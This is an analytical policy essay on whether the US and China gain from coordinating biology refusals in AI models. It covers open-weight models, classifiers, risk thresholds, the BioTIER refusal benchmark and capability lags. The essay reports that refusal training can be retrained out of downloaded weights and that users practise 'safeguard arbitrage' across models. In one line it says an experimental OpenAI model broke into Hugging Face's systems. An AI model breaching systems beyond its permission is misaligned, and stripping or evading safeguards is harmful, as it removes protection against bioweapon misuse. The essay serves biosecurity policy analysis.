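# The weakest-link problem in US–China coordination on biological safeguards for AI models

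## Biological safeguards in US and Chinese AI models

Biological safeguards are measures AI developers use to try to keep their models from helping anyone make or spread a dangerous pathogen. The leading US companies sell access to their strongest models without releasing the models themselves, and train them to refuse requests for such help. Several leading Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download, and those models refuse dangerous biological requests far less often. Someone refused by a US model may therefore be able to ask a Chinese one instead. The weakest-link problem is whether the two countries can gain anything by agreeing on what models should refuse while this remains possible.

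Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, raise concerns about biology because they learn from vast amounts of text, including much of the published literature in medicine and microbiology. Doctors, students and drug researchers use that knowledge for good, but a small part of it could help someone cause an epidemic, and that part is hard to separate cleanly from the rest. Anthropic, the US company that makes Claude, gives two examples in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Makers of a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. People in the field call such work "dual-use".

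Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with the other sources available to them. Anthropic concluded in 2026 that Fable 5, a model it sells to the general public, could give a malicious actor significant uplift if it came without safeguards. Estimates like this rest heavily on expert judgement and depend a good deal on who does the rating. For Mythos 5.1, a model of September 2026, Anthropic asked specialists to work through scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median was 2, which meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Among the chemists, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it a 0.

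### Closed and open-weight models

How a developer can limit uplift depends on who holds the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The largest models have trillions of them. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights. Users send requests to a service run by the developer or a licensed host, and whoever runs it can monitor or restrict the traffic or withdraw the model. ChatGPT and Claude work this way.

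The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model on their own machines and modify it. People often call such models "open-source", but *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of China's open models, notes that many in the field reserve that term for models whose developers also share their training data and code, which few do.

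### Built-in safeguards and service safeguards

Built-in safeguards are part of the model itself. The most common is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests after it has learned from general text. A refusal here is any reply that withholds the substance of what the user asked for. A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. US evaluators call both methods "model-level" safeguards.

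Service safeguards, which the same evaluators call "system-level", are the protections a host runs around the model. In Fable 5, a classifier, which is a smaller AI system, checks whether a request or draft answer involves a restricted topic. If it does, the service passes the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability, which answers instead. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests redirected this way. It knew this would annoy legitimate users, but judged that missing a case of misuse could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier and cut these redirections by about 85 percent. Fable 5 now answers most questions from people asking about lab results or studying for an exam, while professional questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

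Access can vary by customer too. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. Anthropic's policy page (2026) also includes an October 2024 plan to supplement the classifiers with a second, more thorough review of conversations after the fact and a procedure for responding quickly when someone finds a way past the classifiers.

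Refusal training and classifiers can fail separately. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models for developers before release, describes an example in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With all of OpenAI's production safeguards running, the company's flagship model refused every request in one dangerous set. With the biological classifiers off, an early version rarely refused the same requests, although earlier OpenAI models had refused them under the same conditions. SecureBio reported the lapse, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. Customers would probably not have noticed the lapse, because the classifiers made up for the missing refusal training, but the classifiers would not have protected the early version if OpenAI had published its weights.

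Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the developer's classifiers, identity checks or request logs, and the developer cannot recall or patch that copy. Companies that host open-weight models can add their own filters, but a company's filters apply only to people who use its service.

Safeguards built into a model remain when its weights are downloaded, but anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to undo its refusal training. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policy readers, attributes this to how refusal training works: it teaches a model to withhold what it has learned but does not remove the knowledge. Researchers have put more hope in filtering the training data, because material the developer left out is still missing after the download.

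### How US companies decide that a model needs stronger protection

Developers do not put their strongest protections on every model. Anthropic and OpenAI test each new model against written capability thresholds and add safeguards when it reaches a threshold or when they cannot rule out that it has. Much of the testing uses a version of the model without safeguards, because refusals would hide what the model can do.

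Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a known type of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if it can stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists (Anthropic suggests a number in the hundreds) whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. As an example of what "otherwise" means, a footnote describes a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. On that reading, a model's rating does not fall because somebody else has since released a comparable one for free.

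Anthropic's protections for CB-1 models include real-time classifiers, controls on who can be exempted from them, rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses, and security against theft of the weights. The company admits that it is hard to be sure whether a model has reached this level, and it treats its recent strong models as though they had. It says none has reached CB-2. Even so, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company gave Opus 5.5 the expanded safeguards, first used on Fable 5, that also cover dual-use research.

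Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2, the newest model, fell short of CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the main evidence. Participants had 16 hours to work on one of two scientific problems. In one group 13 of 16, and in the other 14 of 16, said they could not have finished in that time without the model. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overrated the novelty of its own ideas. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have changed its mind. The complaint is fair, because participants' opinions of what they could have done alone are weak evidence in either direction, and a threshold with no stated trigger leaves a lot to the judgement of the people applying it.

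OpenAI's equivalent of CB-1 is called High. A model reaches it if it could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it treated the reasoning version as High but said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. By July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave the same rating to all three models in the family, including the cheapest. GPT-6.2 followed in November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate evaluations for High and for a further level, Critical. SecureBio found Astra, the larger GPT-6.2 model, highly capable in biology but not a distinct step beyond its predecessors.

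The two companies' lower thresholds describe nearly the same kind of person, someone with little or no specialist training, and both companies act on suspicion rather than proof. But each company writes its own rules, judges its own models by them and can change them, as Anthropic did in May 2026 when it revised its threshold for new weapons.

### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

The best-known Chinese publishers of weights are Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations releasing powerful models openly by the end of 2025. Their reasons are mostly commercial and professional. Publishing earns a laboratory credibility abroad and attracts outside programmers who adapt the model and build on it. US export controls on advanced chips have pushed Chinese developers towards models that need less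 computing power, which also makes them cheap for others to run. The success of the first releases put pressure on rivals to follow. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's most vocal advocates of closed models, published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 in June 2025. Licences have also loosened. Alibaba restricted some of its 2024 models to research, then released the next generation on terms that allow broad use, modification and redistribution.

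The Chinese government's support has helped open-source AI, though the Stanford study does not treat it as the only factor and sees no guarantee that it will last. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that within a day replaced Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for one kind of programming. The next day, The Wire China reported, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", and in the same speech warned about how AI is advancing.

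Nobody knows exactly how many people use these models, because downloaded copies don't send back usage data. The available counts come from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads there and US developers for 15.8 percent. In September 2025, 63 percent of newly adapted models on the site were based on Chinese models. These figures don't measure the number of users and are more than a year old, but they are consistent with later reports of business use. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes a congressional report that names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American adopters, and lists low cost, easy customisation and good performance as the models' attractions.

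Open-weight models still don't come only from China, and some Chinese models are closed. OpenAI has released the weights of its gpt-oss models, the French company Mistral releases open models, and Amazon joined them in December 2026, according to The Rundown AI (2026) in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*. Alibaba, however, withheld the weights of its flagship Qwen4-Max, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). An agreement on open weights would therefore affect some American and European firms, while an agreement with Chinese firms would cover some closed models.

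### What refusal coordination would consist of

Refusal coordination would mean that US and Chinese developers, or their governments, adopt a common minimum for what models decline in biology and a common way to test it. The shared list of what to decline would have to be drawn up by category so that it does not itself become a guide to misuse. Anthropic writes such rules for its own classifier, and had to rewrite them soon after Fable 5's launch because they flagged so many harmless questions. Companies in two countries would have to agree on borderline cases despite having different laws, customers and research communities.

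A common test would make refusals comparable across developers. It could follow BioTIER, a set of benign, dual-use and high-risk prompts that SecureBio used for its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. To do well, a model must refuse the high-risk prompts and answer the benign ones, so a developer cannot succeed by blocking all biology questions. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99 percent of the safe prompts properly and refused 66 percent of the high-risk ones. The best models refuse more than 90 percent of high-risk prompts by combining built-in and service safeguards. For an open-weight model, testers would have to score the built-in safeguards alone, because a downloader receives no others.

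A minimum standard sets the result a model must reach before its developer releases it. If a closed model later falls below that standard, the company can retrain it, tighten the classifier or take the model offline. An open-weight model has to meet the standard when it is published, because the developer cannot make these changes to copies that others have downloaded.

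## What a weakest link is, and the argument that coordination is pointless

A public good, such as protection from epidemics, benefits everyone in a group, whoever pays for it. Textbooks usually assume that contributions to a public good add up, so one member's large contribution can make up for another's small one. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that many shared benefits work differently. He gave the example of a circular island where each landowner maintains a stretch of the dyke. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so a landowner who builds higher than the neighbours gets no extra protection.

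Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates Hirshleifer's cases with a city that needs walls. In the formulas, x₁ to xₙ are the contributions of the n members, and X is the protection they all get.

- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. The city has one wall, and its strength depends on the combined work of all the builders.
- Maximum, or "best shot": X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). The city has several walls, and only the highest matters.
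- Minimum, or "weakest link": X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). The city has one wall of uneven height, and attackers climb over at the lowest point.

Refusals look like the weakest-link case. If a would-be attacker can ask every model the same question, and every model knows the answer, then whether the attacker gets it depends only on the most permissive model.

Pure weakest-link cases are rare, though. In 1993 Richard Cornes drew attention to what economists now call weaker-link goods, where the smallest contribution matters most but the others also matter. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) gives the example of pest control, where a country that does more than its neighbours still gets some benefit from the extra work. In one of the paper's numerical examples, two countries can each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units. When one has contributed 1 and the other nothing, each gets a benefit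 of 2. A second unit from the same country raises each country's benefit to 3, while a first unit from the other country raises it to 4.

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a short correction to the earlier paper, gives a formula for such in-between cases: X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. The contributions x are ordered from smallest to largest, and the weights w get smaller as the contributions get larger. If every weight is 1, X is the sum of the contributions. If the first weight is 1 and the rest are 0, X is the smallest contribution.

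When contributions add up, each member is tempted to leave the work to others. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody on the island gains by that, because a landowner who neglects the dyke gets flooded too. Varian shows that each member does best to match the other's contribution, up to the point where more protection would not be worth the cost. Many outcomes are therefore stable, from everyone doing nothing to everyone doing as much as the least willing member wants. All the members would prefer the highest of these, and Hirshleifer thought they would probably end up there. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, note that experiments have not supported his prediction.

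### The argument

The case against coordinating refusals between the US and China has four premises:

1. Open-weight Chinese models are about as capable in the relevant parts of biology as closed US models.
2. The Chinese models refuse dangerous requests much less often.
3. Someone refused by one model can switch to another at little cost.
4. No agreement can change this for long, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its built-in safeguards.

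The conclusion is that refusal coordination protects nothing.

This argument is a reconstruction, and most writers who make a similar one state only part of it. SecureBio comes closest to stating the first three premises. Its *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a summary of tests on 52 models, estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open-weight ones. It concludes that even the best closed-model safeguards "offer little practical security" if anyone can freely get a highly capable and permissive open-weight model.

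Hall (2026), in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, quotes Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who doubts that US limits on access can stop capable models from spreading. Stoica argues that once models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious people elsewhere. Stoica was discussing American restrictions on AI in general, not biological safeguards or an agreement with China. Hall also describes people with good intentions switching to a Chinese model. When an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during the summer of 2026, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models. They refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model.

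Some writers support the fourth premise. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, a piece in the newsletter *The Counterfactual*, says that with open weights there is "no company to refuse the request, and no recourse once the weights are out". The Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 465* that most ideas about AI policy and safety "rest on control" by a small number of companies, and that releasing models like Kimi K3 would completely change this.

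### Refusing alone and refusing together

If the first three premises are true, US companies achieve little by refusing on their own, because the people they turn away can go elsewhere. That is a reason to want Chinese companies to refuse as well, so it doesn't follow that coordination is pointless. Similarly, a landowner with a high stretch of dyke can't make the island safer by building higher, but can do so by persuading a neighbour with a low stretch to build.

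Stoica's remark and SecureBio's warning are both about refusals that one country's companies adopt by themselves. SecureBio wants common rules. In *BioTIER*, the paper that introduced the test, its researchers Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) say developers could use the test to set a "minimum safety baseline". This would be meant to prevent "safeguard arbitrage", in which people collect from several models what no single one would give them. Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, also starts from the danger of open models and concludes that the two countries need to cooperate more. However, the main proposals are shared intelligence and standards for screening laboratories, so the paper argues for cooperation on biology in general and only indirectly for common refusals.

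The conclusion that coordination is pointless therefore depends on the fourth premise, that safeguards in a downloaded model won't last. If that premise is true in its strongest form, it hardly matters how often Chinese models refuse. People who wanted to misuse them would strip out the refusals whether the original model refused 30 or 95 percent of dangerous requests. SecureBio's sentence is about models that are capable *and permissive*, but permissiveness matters only if some of the people who download a model leave its refusals in place.

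The premise is also about publishing weights rather than China, since some American models are open and some Chinese ones are closed. Even if it holds, the two governments could still agree on what developers leave out of the training data, or on which models they publish at all. The Wire China suggested in July 2026 that limits on open models may now be necessary, although an emphasis on openness had suited Beijing until then.

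MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that people commonly claim controls on open models are pointless, and rejects the claim. MacCarthy first replies that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models.

That comparison is weak, because a company running a closed model can notice the attempt and cut the user off. The second reply is better. Most people get models from platforms like Hugging Face or large cloud companies, which US law can reach, so a ban would push dangerous models onto sites that ordinary users avoid. This helps less for biology, since someone planning an attack is unusually willing to put up with inconvenience.

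### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much each premise matters. It is a simplification, and the numbers are illustrative. Suppose that US models refuse 95 percent of dangerous requests and Chinese models 33 percent. Of the people who want to misuse a model, 80 percent go to a Chinese one and 20 percent stay with a US one. Each asks once, a refusal stops them, and all the models know the same things. The share of misuse that refusals stop is then

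protection = 0.2 × US refusal rate + 0.8 × Chinese refusal rate.

This is a weaker-link formula of the kind Hirshleifer described, with most of the weight on the lowest contribution.

| Scenario | US refusal rate | Chinese refusal rate | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| US companies refuse still more | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Chinese companies refuse more | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
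| US companies drop to the Chinese rate | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Raising the US refusal rate to 0.99 adds only 0.008 to protection, because it affects only the people who don't switch. Each percentage point on the Chinese rate adds four times as much protection as a point on the US rate. But US refusals still help even when most people switch. If US companies lowered their refusal rate to the Chinese rate, protection would fall from 0.45 to 0.33.

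The table assumes that nobody removes any safeguards. If a share m of switchers use a copy without safeguards, only the remaining 1 − m can be refused. Raising the Chinese rate from 0.33 to 0.70 then adds 0.8 × (1 − m) × 0.37, or about 0.30 × (1 − m). The gain is about 0.15 if half of the switchers use such a copy and 0.03 if nine in ten do. It reaches zero only if all of them do.

The argument that coordination protects nothing requires that nearly everyone who matters would remove the safeguards or get a copy of the model from someone who has, not just that safeguards can be removed. That could be true of the most dangerous people even if it is false of most people. The formula shouldn't give a trained microbiologist with a plan the same weight as a bored teenager. If the microbiologist would use a copy without safeguards and the teenager wouldn't, the calculation overstates what an agreement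 would achieve.

The weakest-link model may also understate the risk, because some people will ask several models and use whichever answers. If two models each refuse 70 percent of dangerous requests and they refuse the same ones, asking both doesn't help. If their refusals are independent, both models refuse only 49 percent of the requests. Part of the value of a common standard therefore comes from getting models to refuse requests on the same topics, even if the average refusal rate doesn't change.

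### Whether groups manage to coordinate

Even when everyone would gain from a higher minimum, they may not reach it. The classic experiment is in van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), and Crawford's *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (1991) gives a full account of it.

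The experimenters put students at Texas A&M University into groups of 14 to 16. In each round every student picked a number from 1 to 7, called their effort, without talking to the others. A student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times the student's own number. If everyone picked 7, each earned $1.30. If everyone picked 1, each earned $0.70. But a student who picked 7 when somebody else picked 1 earned only 10 cents. After each round the experimenters announced the lowest number.

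The students' first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72 percent were choosing 1, the number that led to the worst outcome they could all share. The experimenters then dropped the 10-cent charge, so that a high number cost nothing, and by the fifth round 96 percent of students were choosing 7. When the experimenters restored the charge, 84 percent were choosing 1 within five rounds.

Some of the same students then played in pairs, with the charge still in place. Among those who kept the same partner, 90 percent reached 7 within seven rounds, while the choices of those who got a new partner every round showed no clear trend.

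Crawford attributes the collapse to uncertainty about what the others would do rather than any failure to understand the game. Suppose for simplicity that everyone picks either 7 or 1. With these payoffs, 7 is the better choice only if there is more than a 50 percent chance that all the others pick it too. If each of the others picks 7 with 90 percent probability, a student with one partner should pick 7. In a group of 15, the chance that all fourteen others pick 7 is about 23 percent, so the student should pick 1. Having a fixed partner also helps because picking 7 now may encourage the partner to pick 7 next time.

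The subjects were undergraduates playing for small sums, and economists have since disagreed about how common such collapses are. Coordination was also probably easier for them than it would be for the US and China, because the students all had the same payoffs and wanted the highest outcome equally. In Varian's model, when members value protection differently or pay different prices for it, the group ends up at the level that suits its least willing member. He also shows that if one member moves first and the other can see it, they should reach the best of the stable outcomes. US companies moved first, and Chinese developers have not matched them. One explanation is that Chinese developers expect to gain less from refusals or lose more by them, in which case reassurance alone won't be enough and an agreement would have to change their incentives.

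What developers give up by refusing requests also matters, as the rounds without the charge showed. SecureBio found that almost every model it tested answered almost every harmless biology question, and the lowest score was 75 percent. The models that most often refused dangerous requests did somewhat worse on harmless ones, mostly on questions close to the boundary between the two. If developers can refuse dangerous requests with so little effect on ordinary users, a common minimum should be easier to reach. The evidence is less reassuring for open-weight models, because the strictest models in the test were closed.

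### Two countries or a crowd

The US and China are reasonably comparable to a fixed pair if the two governments are making the choices. The governments deal with each other repeatedly, they can talk, which the students couldn't, and either can test the models that the other's companies publish. If the developers are making the choices, the group is much larger. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable open-weight models. If each government could guarantee its own companies' safeguards, the large group would become something like a pair again.

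The United States and China can't make commitments for other countries, and any country with a capable developer could produce the next permissive model. In the worked example, suppose that Chinese models begin refusing 70 percent of dangerous requests and the switchers all move to a third country's model that refuses 33 percent. Protection then falls back to 0.45. A third-country model has this effect only if it is about as capable as the Chinese ones, so the developers that matter are those able to publish models near the open frontier, which is the highest capability available in any open-weight model.

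An agreement among friendly countries has the opposite weakness. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* recommends that the US and its allies test Chinese models together, use the results to set standards and restrict the models' use, and try to slow China's developers. That might protect businesses that use the models through American hosts, but it does little about someone running a downloaded copy at home, because the countries taking part are mostly not the ones whose models have the lowest refusal rates.

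Models already in circulation are the hardest members of the group to deal with because, as Just Security points out, a ban can't recall weights that people have downloaded. In the experiment's terms, they are players who chose a low number in an earlier round and can never change it. Later promises by Beijing or Washington cannot raise the minimum for anything those models can already do. But no one has made that choice for abilities that no published model has yet, and there the group is limited to the few developers who could be first to publish a model with them.

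## How capable open Chinese models are in biology, and how often they refuse

The case against coordination starts from two testable claims, that open-weight Chinese models are about as capable as closed US models in the relevant parts of biology and that they refuse dangerous requests much less often. The evidence on refusals is strong, although permissive models come from several countries. The evidence on capability is mostly indirect, because testers have measured the general ability of open models many times but have hardly tested their ability in dangerous biology.

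### How far behind open models are in general

Testers usually express the gap as a lead time, the months between a capability first appearing in a closed model and in an open-weight one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it found the best open-weight models three months behind on average. By May 2026 its estimate was four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

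The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, estimates longer lags. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026, and roughly level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the programmer yaroslavvb (2026) found the same model only 3.4 months behind on a different index, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

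Testers have also separately measured models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated in July 2026 that open models were four to seven months behind in this skill, down from six to ten months in 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in October 2026.

| Tester | Date | Models and skills | Open models behind by |
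|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best open models, general | 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open models, general | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2, general | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general | about 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | about 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Leading open models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
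| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included two that were not public, so developers could not have trained on their questions. In one of these, PortBench, a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent, Opus 4.6 scored 60 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. The gaps were much smaller on SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public test of software repair, where the same three models scored 74, 79 and 81.

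The way testers combine the scores matters too. CAISI borrows a method from school examinations, item response theory, which uses one set of results to estimate both how able each student is and how hard each question is. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time.

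A lag in months doesn't show how far an open model is behind the strongest closed model, because closed models sometimes improve a great deal in a few months. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 reached that level, but by June Claude Fable 5 already stood at 60. As yaroslavvb points out, the 3.4 months is the gap at GLM-5.2's level, not its distance from the strongest closed model.

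Some of the disagreement is probably noise. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in April 2026, a score of about 152, with a confidence interval from 148 to 159. The scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI used to illustrate the size of the gap, both fall inside that interval. An average over several models is less noisy than any single model's score, but the change from three months to four is too small to conclude much from.

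An open model can also look close to the frontier or well behind it, depending on the skill tested. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in August 2026 GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 tied at 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Opus 5 at 63 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 61. Two months later, Epoch AI found GLM-5.3 half a year behind in cyber. CAISI, by contrast, found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in cyber than overall. A general index is therefore not a reliable guide to how far a model lags in biology.

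### The gap in biology itself

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a lead time for biology. The title of *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) indicates that the British and American government testers looked at cyber when they examined the model together. CAISI's general score covers cyber, software, natural sciences, mathematics and, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, abstract reasoning. Even Marshall and colleagues, who are biosecurity specialists, cite Epoch AI's general index rather than a biology measurement when they note that open-weight models still trail closed ones.

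The most direct comparison dates from August 2025, when OpenAI was preparing to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b. To learn the worst that someone could do with the model, OpenAI trained a version for misuse and asked SecureBio to test it on biology. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that this version generally did better than an unmodified DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open-weight model SecureBio could compare it with at the time, but fell short of OpenAI's closed o3 models in reliability and depth. In its own follow-up, OpenAI found that two newer Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, were competitive with the modified gpt-oss.

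OpenAI had released o3 in April 2025, so the best open models seem to have been at least four months behind in biology that August, and possibly more, since o3 was no longer the strongest closed model. SecureBio's setup for letting DeepSeek's model browse the web added some uncertainty to this comparison, and OpenAI was judging its own product. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's fuller account of this kind of testing, used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, as an upper limit on what an attacker could get from a closed model. This makes the closed model look more useful to an attacker than the version customers get, which does refuse.

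More recently, SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 on cyber and biology tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but this estimate combines the two fields and doesn't give the gap for biology alone.

CAISI's science tests include some biology, so the results offer another hint. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent, Opus 4.6 scored 91 and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad problems, they scored 74, 72 and 79. GLM-5.2 scored about the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro on both. The eight-month lag nearly disappears on these tests. But scores near the top of a test can't separate strong models well, and both tests use questions with short answers that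 a marker can check. Planning and fixing laboratory work over many days is a different skill, and in CAISI's other fields the Chinese models lagged most on long tasks of that kind.

Tests written specifically for biology have their own faults. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that scores can be too high when the questions resemble a model's training data. Some tests that ask about genetic sequences are also easy to pass using simple statistics, such as sequence length, so a model can pass by pattern matching even if the same test seriously examines another model.

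The argument that coordination is pointless requires Chinese models to be good enough, even if they are weaker than American ones, that someone planning harm would lose little by using one. OpenAI's ratings help somewhat in judging this, because the company gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 its High rating for biology. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5 in general, and GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2. If biological ability roughly follows general ability, then by the spring of 2026 open Chinese models had reached the level at which OpenAI had started adding its strongest biological protections.

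Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorts models into green, yellow and red zones of risk, and a model in the yellow zone calls for stronger protections and controlled release. By July 2025, the lab could not rule out that most of the models it tested were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, though it said it would need more detailed study to claim anything further.

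### How BioTIER measures refusals

The evidence on refusals is much better, mainly because of BioTIER, a benchmark that Marshall and colleagues built at SecureBio. Fifteen PhD specialists in fields such as virology, microbiology and biosecurity wrote its 542 prompts by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of review and was included only if the reviewers agreed.

The prompts fall into three sets. The first has 249 prompts on the small part of biology that could contribute to a catastrophe. Marshall and colleagues want developers to leave this material out of training data and to refuse requests for it from nearly everyone. The second has 149 prompts on dual-use research, which they would open to verified scientists. A model sold to the general public should refuse all 398 prompts in these two sets and answer the remaining 144, which are harmless. Ten of the 24 themes in the harmless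 set, such as general questions about biosafety, are deliberately close to the boundary, to catch models that refuse anything that sounds alarming.

The writers varied the prompts' length, tone, directness and implied level of skill so that a model couldn't do well by reacting to particular words. Marshall and colleagues then tested 52 models from ten developers, five American, four Chinese and one French. They ran each prompt ten times on each model, producing about 280,000 replies. Each run was a single message with no tools or follow-up questions, and models with reasoning settings used the highest one publicly available.

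A reply counted as a refusal if the developer's own filter stopped it. Otherwise three smaller AI models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, decided by majority vote whether it contained the substance of what the user had asked for. If so, the reply counted as an answer, even if it included warnings or completed only part of the task. Replies with only general information counted as refusals. The three models agreed with one another on about 96 percent of the replies they graded, similar to the rate of agreement between human and AI graders.

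### What the 52 models refused

Refusal rates on the 398 dangerous prompts ranged from 5.6 to 96.4 percent across models. Marshall and colleagues found only ten prompts (2.5 percent) that every model refused in at least seven of its ten runs. This is roughly the minimum safeguard the models share today without any agreement.

| Group | Share of dangerous prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's larger models from Opus 4 onwards, most versions (closed, US) | 90 to 96 percent |
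| OpenAI's and xAI's main reasoning models (closed, US) | mostly 65 to 80 percent |
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight, US) | 47.1 percent |
| gpt-oss-20b (open-weight, US) | 37.1 percent |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight, China) | 33.4 percent |
| Mistral's models (France) | 9 to 10 percent |

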